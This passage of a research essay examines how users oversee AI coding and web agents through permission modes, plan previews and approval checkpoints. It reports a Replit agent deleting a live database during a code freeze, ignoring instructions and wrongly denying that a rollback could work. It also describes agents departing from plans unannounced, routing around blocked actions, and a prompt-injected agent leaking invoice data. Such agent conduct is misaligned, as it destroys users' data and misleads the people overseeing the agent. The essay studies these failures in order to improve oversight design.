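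Settings may apply differently to work that the user isn't watching. Coding agents can hand parts of a task to sub-agents, which work on them separately. In auto mode, Claude Code applies the main session's rules to every sub-agent and ignores any permission mode in the sub-agent's own configuration. A user who configured a sub-agent to plan without editing would therefore be wrong to assume that it can't edit. Auto mode also normally asks the user when the agent first tries to read a file outside the project, but in a background session the agent reads the file without asking.

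The starting mode also depends on where the user opens a session. If a team makes plan mode the default for a project, terminal sessions will start in it. The setting does not apply to sessions started in Anthropic's extension for VS Code, a popular code editor.

The mode can change without the user choosing to change it. If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or twenty in a session, auto mode pauses and Claude Code asks the user for approval again. Approving the action resumes auto mode, so a user who meant to permit one command also turns off the approval requests. On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new sessions on several of its plans. Users who had not chosen a default got a single notice in the terminal, at the top of their first affected session. Anyone who misses it has to learn of the change from the status bar or the lack of approval requests.

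### A restriction in words alone

Users also restrict agents by giving them instructions, such as "don't publish anything until I've looked at it". In auto mode, Claude Code's classifier treats such an instruction as a reason to block the action. But the classifier finds the instruction by rereading the conversation, and when a conversation gets too long, the software condenses the earlier part and may remove the instruction. Anthropic advises users who need a guarantee to write a rule that denies the action.

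In a terminal session where bypass mode is available, Claude Code's plan mode instructs the model not to edit files but does not block edits the model attempts.

In July 2025, a coding agent made by Replit deleted a live database. The user, Jason Lemkin, posted on X that this happened during a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change the software. SFist (2025) describes his screenshots, in which the agent called its actions a "catastrophic failure of judgment" and wrote that it had ignored an instruction to show all changes before making them. According to Fortune (2025), the agent also told Lemkin that he could not restore the data by rolling the database back. In a post that LatestLY reproduces, Lemkin wrote that the rollback had worked after all.

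Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, confirmed the deletion on 20 July. He wrote that the agent, while working in development, had deleted data from the production database, the one in live use, and that this "should never be possible". California Insider's *AI Coding Platform Deletes Entire Company Database, Then Denies It* reports that Masad also said Replit had backups and would refund Lemkin. He acknowledged the complaints about the freeze, but this does not confirm the agent's explanation of why it acted. In one message quoted by Tom's Hardware, the agent wrote that it had "panicked instead of thinking". The model wrote this after the deletion, and it is weak evidence of the cause, especially since the agent was wrong about the rollback.

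Masad announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from production ones, improve rollback, and add a planning-only mode so that users could work with the agent without risking live code. The plan to add this mode suggests that the freeze had existed only in Lemkin's instructions. If so, he made no mode error in the usual sense, because Replit had no frozen mode for him to lose track of. The deletion was still an automation surprise, and the interface could have made it less likely by showing him that the agent could still write to the live database.

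### What a mode display should show

European authorities set a special condition for the A320's autopilot that would also suit agents. As quoted by the FAA, it requires an indication of the active mode and of all modes the pilot has armed (set to engage later). The position of the selection button does not count as an indication.

For an agent, this means displaying what the software is enforcing, which may differ from what the user last selected. For example, if auto mode is unavailable, Claude Code starts in Manual even when the user's settings specify auto. The display should also show pending changes. If approving an action will resume auto mode, the user should be able to see that before approving it.

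The failures described above suggest five things to display. The examples in the table are invented.

| What to show | Failure it addresses | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Current authority | The user knows the label but not what it permits | "Can delete files in this folder and publish code without asking" |
| Scope | The user doesn't know which sessions or sites a permission covers | "Applies to this session and three sub-agents" |
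| Expiry | The user has forgotten a standing permission | "Python commands allowed since March, no end date" |
| Changes the user did not make | The software has changed the mode or the default | "New sessions now start in auto mode; yours used to start in Manual" |
| Limits without enforcement | The user takes an instruction for a lock | "You asked for no changes, but the agent can still write to the live database" |

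The first row follows the example of the "-3300" display, which gives the command in units that a pilot can hardly confuse with degrees. "Auto mode on" is the kind of display the Commission criticised, because the user has to decode it. OpenAI's Codex app has had an even less informative option, "Custom (config.toml)", which names the file that holds the permissions but doesn't list any of them.

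A status bar would be too small to describe everything the agent is allowed to do. Claude Code's documentation lists more than forty kinds of action that the auto mode classifier blocks by default, and some of the distinctions are subtle. For example, the agent may normally publish to the project's main branch, but not with a forced push, which can overwrite work already there. A designer would do better to show only whether the agent can take the most consequential actions, such as deleting, publishing, sending and paying, and leave the other rules one click away.

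Users would have less to remember if permissions expired. An approval could end with the task unless the user extends it. Claude in Chrome's newer side panel instead keeps the user's choice of mode for future sessions. This is convenient for someone who wants the same mode every day, but a user who chooses to skip approvals for one harmless task will still be skipping them during the next task.

Notices should be more prominent when the agent gains permissions than when it loses them. A user who overlooks a new restriction will probably find the agent waiting for an answer, which wastes time but does little harm. They may not discover an overlooked permission until they see what the agent did with it. The display could therefore require the user to acknowledge new permissions before they take effect, and show an unobtrusive message about new restrictions.

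Researchers could test mode awareness by interrupting people during ordinary work, hiding the screen, and asking which mode the agent is in, whether it would ask before deleting a particular folder, and what would cause the mode to change. Anthropic's usage figures don't measure this awareness. A quarter of interactive Claude Code sessions start in bypass mode, but some of those users may have chosen it for that session, while others may have set it months ago and forgotten.

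## Does seeing the plan first help people foresee what the agent will do?

A permission mode limits what an agent may do, but the user still doesn't know which permitted actions to expect. A plan preview is a list of intended steps that the user sees, and can often edit, before the agent acts. In Endsley's model, it supports projection, the third level of awareness. For the museum tickets, the plan might be to open the booking page, find a slot for two on Saturday afternoon, put the tickets in the basket, and pay with the stored card. A user who reads it learns that the agent plans to pay without checking back and has no instructions for a sold-out Saturday.

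A preview also suits people who don't want to watch an agent work. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) argues for human control before and after an agent's actions instead of during them, because constant monitoring defeats the purpose of an autonomous agent. Developers already work this way to some extent. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar and Passi (2026) interviewed 17 developers and found that planning with the agent was one of the ways they oversaw it. But a plan helps users foresee what the agent will do only if they can tell a good plan from a bad one and the agent then follows the plan.

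### How users and agents plan together

Magentic-UI, an open-source research prototype from Microsoft, is built around co-planning, in which the user and the agent plan together. *Magentic-UI* (Mozannar, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) describes an LLM agent called the Orchestrator, which directs several others that browse the web, write and run code, or handle files. The user types a request, and the Orchestrator asks a question if it finds the request unclear. It then drafts a plan in plain language. Each step has a title, some details and the name of the agent that will do it. The user can edit the steps directly, ask for changes in a message or have the Orchestrator draft a new plan. Execution starts only when the user accepts the plan.

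The Orchestrator then takes the steps in order. Before each instruction to another agent, it checks whether the current step is complete and the plan still works. If the step is complete, it moves to the next one and a progress bar advances. If it decides the plan has to change, it goes back to planning and asks the user to approve the new version. The user can also pause the work, change the remaining steps or take over the browser.

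Magentic-UI has other features for keeping users involved. An "action guard" asks the user to approve actions that may be irreversible, whether or not they were in the plan. When a task ends, the user can open each step to see what the agents did. Users can run several tasks at once, and a marker shows which ones need their input. They can also save a plan that worked and run it again.

Mozannar and colleagues argue that planning first brings out misunderstandings before the agent has spent minutes or hours on the wrong task. It also lets users add what they know. For example, if the agent plans to look for a Surface laptop charger on Amazon, a user who knows that only Microsoft sells the official one can change that step. The researchers also expect users to monitor the agent less closely after agreeing on a plan.

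Cocoa, a tool for scientific researchers, puts the plan inside the document where the user is working. In the 2024 version (Feng, Pu and colleagues, *Cocoa*), the user highlights a question, the agent proposes a few plans, and the user picks one. The user can then edit the steps like any bulleted list and use a switch on each step to assign it to the agent or to themselves. If an edit makes the later steps incoherent, Cocoa replaces them. The user can run the whole plan or go one step at a time, correcting each result before the next step uses it. For example, a user can delete irrelevant papers from a list before the agent summarises the rest, or change the plan after seeing the list and run it again from there. This works well for literature searches because their steps are easy to repeat, unlike a ticket purchase.

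Feng and colleagues had 16 researchers work on open questions from their own projects, using both Cocoa and a chat interface with the same underlying agent. The median rating for how easily they could steer the system was 4 out of 5 with Cocoa and 3 with chat. Ratings of ease of use and general usefulness did not differ significantly. With Cocoa, participants spent 34% of the session only inspecting output, compared with 54% with chat, and they spent more time changing it. This is encouraging because Endsley and Kiris attributed much of the loss of awareness under automation to passive processing.

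However, steering an agent differs from predicting it, and the researchers did not ask participants what the agent would do next. The chat interface also lacked the editable plan and the editable results, so the comparison can't show how much the plan contributed. Feng and colleagues acknowledge that a chat agent with an editable plan would have helped to separate their effects.

Mozannar and colleagues tested the value of user input by having a language model play the user on 162 question-answering tasks. Magentic-UI completed 30.3% of the tasks alone and 51.9% with a simulated user that had extra information about how to solve them. But besides commenting on the plan, the simulated user helped when the agent got stuck and supplied an answer when the agent gave none. A language model will also read every plan it is given, which people may not.

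### Can people recognise a bad plan?

*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) provides the most detailed evidence on how people judge plans. The study recruited participants online and analysed results from 248 of them. Each participant worked with an agent on six simulated everyday tasks, so no real money was involved. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an early model by current standards.

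About half of the participants could edit the agent's plan by adding, deleting, rewriting or splitting steps, while the others could not change it. Independently of this, about half checked each action as the agent worked and could approve it, give feedback or specify a different action, while the others let the agent run. This made four groups of 60 to 64 people. All four groups judged a plan, so the experiment tests the effect of editing a plan rather than seeing one.

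The plans were flawed for three of the tasks (exchanging currency, repaying a credit card and booking a television repair) and correct for the other three (setting alarms, booking flights and planning a trip to Japan). Participants said whether they trusted each plan to produce a correct outcome. He and colleagues counted this trust as calibrated if the participant trusted a plan rated 5 out of 5 for quality or distrusted one rated lower.

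Participants' trust was calibrated only about half the time in every group, and letting them edit the plan did not improve calibration, because they trusted most plans whether or not the plans were correct. The published figures imply that the two groups that could not edit, which judged the same plans, trusted flawed and correct plans equally often, 87% of the time. Across all participants, the correlation between plan quality and trust was only 0.06.

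The table shows how often each group ended with a correct result.

| Task | Quality of the agent's plan (out of 5) | Neither edited nor checked | Edited the plan | Checked the actions | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | 2 | 0% | 10% | 0% | 13% |
| Repay credit card | 3 | 78% | 66% | 72% | 75% |
| Book television repair | 3 | 44% | 36% | 42% | 52% |
| Set alarms | 5 | 95% | 75% | 89% | 82% |
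| Book flights | 5 | 98% | 92% | 91% | 90% |
| Plan trip to Japan | 5 | 6% | 3% | 23% | 22% |
| Average | 3.8 | 54% | 47% | 53% | 56% |

The averages do not differ significantly. Editing the plan significantly improved the result for the currency exchange and worsened it for the alarms. Checking the actions helped significantly only with the trip to Japan.

Editing often made good plans worse. In the groups that could edit plans, the average quality of the three correct plans fell from 5.0 to between 4.3 and 4.8, while the currency plan improved only from 2.0 to about 2.4. Of the 121 participants who could edit plans, 104 changed at least one. Compared with people who let the agent do everything, those who could edit found the work more demanding and frustrating and were less confident in the plans. Their confidence was no better calibrated, so their added doubt did not help them pick out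 the flawed plans.

### Why a wrong plan can look right

The currency task shows how a plan can mislead a careful reader. The request was to buy 10,000 euros with dollars and then sell 5,000 dollars for euros. The agent's plan put both transactions in one step. The software turned each main step into one action, so the agent made one exchange and skipped the other. In the groups without editing, nobody got a correct result, yet 80 to 89% of people had trusted the plan.

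Comparing that plan with the request would not have revealed the mistake, because the plan included both transactions. To find it, a reader had to know how the software would carry out the step. The tutorial had explained that each step could contain only one action, but many participants who could have split the step did not. He and colleagues think the plans seemed trustworthy because they had a clear, logical structure and covered most of what the user had asked for. One participant mostly left the plans unchanged because "they looked fine".

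A language model can write a well-organised list of steps whether or not the steps will work, so users can't infer much from how neat the list is. They may be used to judging plans written by people, and a person who writes a vague or muddled plan often hasn't thought the task through.

The calibration figures measure whether people trusted correct plans and distrusted flawed ones, but the quality of a plan did not always determine the outcome. The agent working alone repaid the credit card correctly 78% of the time despite its flawed plan, so most people who trusted that plan were right about the result but counted as poorly calibrated. For the trip to Japan, the plan was correct, and 81% of the people who could not edit it trusted it. They counted as well calibrated, although the agent working alone succeeded only 6% of the time. It usually failed because it chose an itinerary that did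 not match the request.

Current agents probably write far fewer flawed plans than GPT-3.5-turbo did, so the success rates are a poor guide to today's products. People may still have trouble recognising a bad plan, since users who read one good plan after another could lose vigilance, as the operators Bainbridge described did.

### Preventing a problem and correcting one

Better agents and a more realistic setting may make plans more useful than He and colleagues found. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, had 48 participants supervise agents on the live web. They compared four oversight strategies, defined by delegation structure (roughly, how the user hands over the work) and engagement level (roughly, how involved the user stays).

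Agents took problematic actions less often under the plan-based strategies, but these strategies did not improve users' success at intervening as much once a problematic action became visible. In general, the choice of strategy affected how often users encountered problematic actions more reliably than it affected their ability to correct them. No strategy was best on every subjective measure, and the clearest context-dependent differences were in trust.

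In the museum example, a user who sees the plan in advance might add "ask me if Saturday is full", which would prevent the agent from choosing Sunday. But the plan wouldn't make it easier to notice if the agent then added a special exhibition to the basket. The user would have approved a step called "put the tickets in the basket", which gives them no reason to look at the basket more closely.

Chen and colleagues also found that to intervene, users needed both controls and the ability to recognise, while the agent was working, that a risky moment called for their judgement. A stop button doesn't help someone who sees the agent filling in an ordinary form and doesn't realise that it opens an account. This complicates the idea of moving human control to before and after the agent's actions, since some problems only become recognisable while the agent is acting.

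The lower rate of problematic actions could have several causes. Users may have removed risky steps from the plans, or the agents may have behaved more predictably when they had detailed instructions. The lower rate doesn't contradict the results of He and colleagues. They measured whether the final outcome was correct, and an agent that avoids every problematic action can still book the wrong repair slot.

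### What a plan cannot show

An agent makes many choices only when it reaches the relevant step of its plan. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that someone who approves a high-level plan cannot catch an error in a low-level argument (a value the agent gives to a tool, such as a date or an amount). For example, a user who approves the step "Find a slot on Saturday afternoon" cannot tell from it whether the agent will later enter the 14th or the 21st.

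Such errors were common in He and colleagues' experiment. Of the 717 cases in which the plan had the top quality rating, 235, about a third, ended with a wrong result. In 49% of these failures, the agent chose the right kinds of action but got at least one value wrong. In another 49%, it failed to produce a valid action at some step. Only the remaining 3% involved choosing the wrong kind of action, the sort of error a list of steps would be most likely to help a user notice.

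Mozannar and colleagues saw similar problems when they asked 12 people to run three tasks at once in Magentic-UI. The tasks were ordering a pizza, collecting tuna recipes, and working out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The agent used Monday prices when one participant had asked for a weekend day, and assumed that another participant did not live in Washington State. A third participant noticed that the agent was looking up aquarium prices somewhere other than the official website, but trusted it anyway. All three behaviors are consistent with a plan to "find the ticket prices". Magentic-UI's plans were also short, with a median of two steps on three of the four benchmarks the researchers used.

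Plans can also go out of date. The agent usually writes the plan before it has seen most of the pages it will use, and Saturday's last tickets may sell while the user is reading the plan. Saved plans are especially likely to be out of date, because a website may have changed since the plan last worked. When an action has been on hold, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) recommends that the software re-evaluate every action that depends on it against current conditions before the agent continues. A plan that the user accepted in the morning and the agent runs in the afternoon needs the same check.

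An agent may also depart from the plan without telling the user, as in many of the complaints that Mittal and colleagues collected on Reddit. Magentic-UI is designed to prevent this by asking the user to approve a new plan, but it asks only when the Orchestrator decides that the old one needs replacing. The progress bar shows the Orchestrator's own assessment of its progress, so it advances even when the Orchestrator wrongly judges a step to be complete.

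Magentic-UI's benchmark results suggest how much this depends on clear signs of failure. On WebGames, the agent changed its plan in 52.9% of tasks, roughly the same as its failure rate. Each WebGames task displays a password when the agent succeeds, so a missing password shows that the task is unfinished. The other benchmarks had no such signal, and the agent had to judge when to stop. Most everyday tasks give only a partial signal. For example, a museum's confirmation page shows that a purchase went through, but not that the agent compared prices first as it had planned.

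Participants in the Magentic-UI study disagreed about how well the agent kept to its plans. Four described it as faithful, while three were disappointed that it did not incorporate their changes. One of the three said "it seemed like it had a set idea of what it wanted to do". Three participants wanted changes to the plan to be more visible. If the agent departs from its plan without telling the user, someone who assumes it followed the plan may be worse off than someone who never saw one, because the plan leaves them with a specific but mistaken idea of what happened.

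### Making departures noticeable

The user can only notice a departure if the plan is precise enough for something to count as one. An agent that plans to "buy suitable tickets" has hardly any way to break its plan. A better preview for the museum might be:

1. On the museum's own website, look for two adult tickets on Saturday 14 November, between 12:00 and 17:00.
2. If there are none, stop and ask.
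3. Put only those two tickets in the basket, for no more than 40 euros in total.
4. Show the basket, then pay with the stored card.

Ordinary software can compare the website, date, number of tickets and price limit with the page while the agent works. If the basket contains tickets for the 15th, the interface can warn the user even if the agent doesn't mention it. The user also learns from the second step what will happen if the first one fails, which the agent in the original example didn't specify.

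He and colleagues suggest showing the predicted action beside each step while the user is still editing the plan. In the currency task, a user would have seen a single exchange next to a step that described two. They have not tested this idea, and it would work best for the first few steps. An agent that hasn't opened the museum's calendar can't predict which slot it will click, so the preview should mark later steps as provisional.

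Longer plans are not necessarily better. Some participants in He and colleagues' study found the plans too detailed, and five of the 12 people in the Magentic-UI study found its plans wordy or complained that one step combined several ideas. Designers could give each step a single purpose and reserve detail for dates, prices, recipients and anything the agent can't undo.

When a plan changes, the interface should keep the version the user accepted and mark the change on it, for example "Saturday afternoon, now Sunday afternoon, because Saturday is sold out". Cocoa replaces outdated steps with new ones, but some of its users wanted to keep the old steps to refer to their results. If the agent spends money, overwriting the plan also removes the only record of what the user agreed to. A progress bar could also mark which completed steps have a receipt or confirmation page to support them.

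Only some departures from the plan need the user's attention. If the agent uses the museum's search box instead of its menu, a line in the record is enough. If it changes the date, the price or the recipient, the user should find out before the agent takes any step that depends on the change. *AI Agents Under EU Law* proposes that software trace which planned actions depend on one another, so that an agent waiting for an answer can continue with the actions that don't depend on it. While the user decides about Sunday, the agent could look up trains to the museum for both days, but it could not pay for the tickets.

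## When should an agent stop for approval, and what should it show?

Even a precise plan leaves some decisions for later, so many agents consult the user while they work. At an approval checkpoint, the agent stops until the user accepts or refuses an action. An agent that stops too rarely may build twenty more steps on a mistake before the user finds it. If it stops too often, the user saves little effort and may start accepting requests without reading them, a tendency called approval fatigue.

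### Calculating when to check

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) treat the timing of checks as a problem of saving the user's time. They first watched eight people use three commercial or open-source agents for tasks such as booking a trip and copying invoices into a spreadsheet. Participants mostly waited until the agent had finished before checking its work, and seven of the eight disliked this. One agent let users take over at any moment, but six participants said they were still unsure when to look.

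People followed much the same cycle to deal with errors across tasks, which Zhou and colleagues call Confirmation, Diagnosis, Correction, Redo. The user compares the result with what they expected (confirmation). If it looks wrong, they go through the steps from the beginning to find the first bad one (diagnosis) and tell the agent how to fix it (correction). The agent then repeats that step and everything after it (redo).

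The model turns this cycle into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step *i*, and the agent will next stop for a check after step *j*. The expected time from there to the end of the task, in slightly simplified notation, is:

$$T(i,j) = c_j + P \cdot V(j) + \sum_{m=i+1}^{j} F_m \left( D_m + K_m + R_m + V(m-1) \right)$$

- $c_j$ is the time the user needs for the check.
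- $P$ is the probability that every step since the last check is right, found by multiplying the steps' individual probabilities.
- $V(j)$ is the expected time still to come after step *j* if the remaining checks are in the best places.
- $F_m$ is the probability that step *m* is the first wrong one.
- $D_m$, $K_m$ and $R_m$ are the times for inspecting the steps up to *m*, explaining the correction, and redoing steps *m* to *j*.
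- $V(m-1)$ appears because a redone step can fail again, so only the steps before *m* count as verified.

The formula leaves out the time the agent takes to do each step once, because that time is the same under every schedule. A program works backwards from the last step and picks the next checkpoint that gives the lowest total.

In a hypothetical example, a task has four steps, each with an 80% chance of being right. A check takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 5, and redoing one takes 20. The example leaves out the time spent explaining corrections, because the user has to correct every error no matter when the checks happen.

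If the user checks every step, the expected time for one step, *x*, is 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 20 + *x*), so *x* is 18.75 seconds, or 75 seconds for all four steps. If the user checks after every second step, the expected time for a pair, *y*, is 10 + 0.2 × (5 + 40 + *y*) + 0.16 × (10 + 20 + 18.75). The middle term covers an error in the first step of the pair, and the last term covers an error in the second. Solving for *y* gives 33.5 seconds, or 67 seconds for both pairs. With a single check at the end, the same calculation gives 80 seconds for all four steps.

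| Chance that each step is right | Check every step | Check after steps 2 and 4 | Check only at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 75 s | 67 s | 80 s |
| 95% | 47 s | 30 s | 25 s |

With the more reliable agent, checking only at the end becomes fastest. A designer who wanted only to save time would therefore remove checkpoints as agents improved, which is when Endsley expects people to be least aware of what automation is doing. The model also assumes that a user who checks always notices any error.

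Zhou and colleagues tested their schedules with 48 people from a university. Participants supervised simulated agents that filled shopping carts, edited images or played a cooking game, in tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Each person did every kind of task both with intermediate checks and with a single check at the end. Intermediate checks cut the average completion time by 13.54%, from 264.7 to 228.9 seconds, and 39 of the 48 participants preferred them. Most of the benefit came when errors occurred near the start of a task, where the checks saved about 29% of the time. They saved about 2% for errors in the middle and made the task 4.5% slower for late errors.

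The study compared the calculated checkpoints only with a check at the end, so one check halfway through might have saved as much time. Six of each participant's seven trials also contained an error, which gave people good reason to look carefully.

The study didn't test whether participants knew what the agent had done or would do next, so the time saved is weak evidence of their awareness. Some results suggest that awareness may have improved. Each intermediate check took 38% less time on average, because people had only the latest steps to consider, and some participants said that checking at the end left them confused about where to look. But people can also finish a check sooner by glancing at the screen and clicking "correct", so whether checkpoints raise awareness depends on what people do when the agent stops.

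### Do people read what they approve?

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that Claude Code users accept 93% of approval requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many users were clicking reflexively.

The acceptance rate alone can't show this, because it also depends on how many requests deserve a refusal. Suppose 30 of an agent's 1,000 requests are bad. A user who reads every request and refuses only the bad ones accepts 97%. A user who refuses 30 at random also accepts 97%, but stops only about one bad request on average. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they are shown, so they don't accept everything. However, a plan contains more to object to than a single command does, and rejecting it may just be a way of asking for changes.

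Planting a bad request gives better evidence. Anthropic had a research vendor hire 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and replace one permission request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests.

The testers had little to lose because they were not working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the result as an argument for replacing manual approval. Low stakes might explain why so few testers caught the command, but they are a weaker explanation for why the catch rate fell as requests accumulated. Boredom with a long paid test may have contributed to that decline. The result is much better evidence of approval fatigue than the 97% figure, but it probably can't be used to estimate how often developers miss a dangerous command when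 working on their own code.

Developers say they read some permission requests more closely than others. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Of those, 47.7% said they read requests carefully, 33.6% said they skim, and 20.6% said they approve by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something". But 76.6% said they look more closely when a request would let the agent write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected.

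Approving routine requests quickly and saving attention for dangerous ones is sensible if people can tell them apart at a glance. The results with planted commands suggest that people often can't, or that they stop looking. People may also overstate how carefully they read.

Reducing the number of approval requests does not necessarily make people better at judging the ones that remain. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day. The agent proposed 18 actions, seven of which went beyond the user's instructions, such as buying an airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

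Participants who had to decide on every action blocked 59.6% of the seven unrequested actions. A second group saw only ten requests, chosen by a language model, which included all seven unrequested actions, and blocked 53.9% of the seven. A third group first set a standing rule of "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action, such as spending money. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most decisions during the day. They saw about 11 requests on average and blocked about 20 percentage points less than the first group (95% confidence interval 8 to 32 points). In the third group, 148 unrequested actions ran, and participants had approved 133 of them.

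Fatigue is unlikely to be the main cause, since 18 requests in a session of about 11 minutes is not many. The actions may have looked reasonable. For example, nearly everyone approved a call to the airport to confirm a flight. Some participants may also have wanted the travel insurance the agent offered, though Yan counted buying it as going too far because nobody had asked for it. It is less clear why people with standing rules approved more. They may have assumed their rules had already dealt with the real dangers, but Yan did not test this and recruited some of that group separately.

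### From approving to interrupting

Experienced users of Claude Code approve fewer actions individually and interrupt the agent more often. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. Over the same range, interruptions rose from 5% to about 9% of turns, where a turn lasts from when the agent starts working to when it stops. The data come from late 2025 and early 2026, before auto mode existed.

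Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. New users who approve each action can object before it runs, so they have little need to interrupt. Experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong. On this view, people can stop approving every step and still pay attention.

The figures are consistent with that, but other explanations are possible. Experienced users may give the agent harder tasks that need more correction, as Anthropic acknowledges. People who reach 750 sessions may also have been more willing to trust agents from the start. The technology news site The Decoder stressed how small the rise in interruptions was. In the 91% of turns without an interruption, the user may have followed every step and found nothing wrong, or may not have been watching.

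### Letting a classifier decide

Auto mode spares users most approval requests by having a classifier review the riskier actions. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026), it became available as a preview in March and to all Claude Code users in July. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would also become the default for new sessions in most Claude apps on three of its plans.

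Anthropic sorts the actions the classifier blocks by default into four groups: destroying or leaking data, weakening security, acting on things the agent has no reason to trust, and bypassing review or affecting other people's work. The classifier also checks whether the user asked for the action. For instance, a request to "clean up old branches" does not authorise the agent to delete a batch of them from a shared server.

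The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions. The software removes the agent's explanations because they could lead the classifier to approve a bad action. It also removes the contents of files and web pages, where an attacker may have planted instructions.

A fast version of the classifier first checks each action and errs towards blocking. A slower version rechecks whatever the fast one flags. On 10,000 real actions from Anthropic's staff, the fast version alone blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the slower version also raised the share of harmful actions missed from 6.6% to 17%, measured on 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had consented to.

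These tests were much harder than the one with planted commands, in which the classifier blocked 89% of what the testers saw. A sample of 52 is also too small for a precise error rate. Anthropic writes that auto mode is clearly better for people who would otherwise skip all checks, but arguably worse for someone who reads every request carefully. Anthropic still recommends that users review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to live systems.

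Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But users choose their own mode and may prefer manual approval for riskier work.

All these results concern harm, and none measures whether people in auto mode know what their agent is doing. They may know less, because when the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries another way without asking. This saves an interruption, but the user may never learn that the agent tried to publish a private report. A short notice of each blocked attempt would tell the user without requiring a decision.

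### What a single request leaves out

A person who reads every request may still lack the facts to judge it. *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval designs, found that most requests in current products consist of a raw command on one line. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run "python3 setup.py". It looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run anything in that script. Of the 290 problem reports the paper analyses, 31 involved requests that gave the user too little information.

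Even a full description of each action can leave a user unaware of their combined effect. Suppose a user tells an agent to spend no more than 40 euros at the museum. The agent asks to buy tickets for 24 euros, then to add a special exhibition for 12, then an audio guide for 9. Each request is under 40 euros, but together they come to 45, and a user who has forgotten the first two will approve the third.

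*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a case that is harder to spot. A user asks an agent to send an auditor summary totals only. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The recipient is approved, the tool is permitted, and the file name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that sending the file would violate the user's instruction.

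Their solution, the Cumulative Consent Ledger, is an approval screen that connects the pending action with what led to it. The user's original restriction appears word for word at the top, above the exact file, tool and recipient. Those details come from a recorder that logs what the agent does, not from the agent's own description. This matters because mismatches between agents' actions and their descriptions were among the most frequent errors Zhou and colleagues saw. In one case, the list of actions read "click July 4th" while the agent's screen showed 9 July.

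The ledger then shows the combined consequence: "The attachment was built from raw invoice rows." The user still has to compare this sentence with the restriction, because the screen does not label the action a violation. They can open the logged events behind the sentence, and the screen marks any missing evidence.

To produce that sentence, the software tracks where each file came from. If the agent reads three files, then writes a new one, the software treats the new file as derived from all three. This will sometimes be too cautious, but it keeps sensitive material in the record when the agent copies it under another name.

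Hossain and colleagues tested the screen with 80 volunteers, divided equally among four interfaces. Each volunteer decided on 12 requests, half of which would have violated the user's restrictions, for a total of 960 decisions. One comparison interface was a chronological log with the same facts as the ledger, so comparing those two shows the effect of organising information rather than adding it.

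| Interface | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Comprehension score | Median decision time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Details, restriction and chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Cumulative Consent Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

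Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts, and the further gain from organising them is uncertain. After statistical adjustment, people approved 7.9 percentage points fewer unsafe requests with the ledger than with the log, but the 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true difference) runs from 19.7 points fewer to 3.8 points more. Adjusted comprehension was 5.1 points higher with the ledger, with an interval from −4.1 to 14.8. The ledger also saved about 5.4 seconds, with an interval that only just excludes zero. Hossain and colleagues did not register their analyses in advance and describe them as exploratory.

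The ledger did no better than the log when a violation depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each interface. One sentence may be too short to explain how material passed through several files. In these cases, the screen might need to show the whole chain, which would give people more to read.

A consequence statement can also be wrong. In a separate test, the software behind the ledger detected 107 of 120 violations. If it misses one, the user may see a reassuring sentence, and Hossain and colleagues have not yet tested whether people would notice the mistake.

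People took about twice as long with the ledger as with a short description. An agent that showed the ledger for a hundred requests a day would take up nearly half an hour more of the user's time. Half the requests the volunteers saw were bad, but real users would seldom find anything wrong. Such a detailed screen makes sense only if the agent rarely stops for approval.

### Choosing the checkpoints

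The benefit of stopping for approval depends on the chance that the action is wrong, the chance that the user will notice, and the loss that a refusal would prevent. Suppose an agent is about to buy non-refundable tickets for 40 euros, and there is a 5% chance that they are for the wrong day. Stopping saves 2 euros on average if the user always notices the error, but about 27 cents if the user notices as rarely as Anthropic's testers did. Showing the requested day next to the day in the basket, such as "Saturday" next to "Sunday", may therefore help more than adding another stop.

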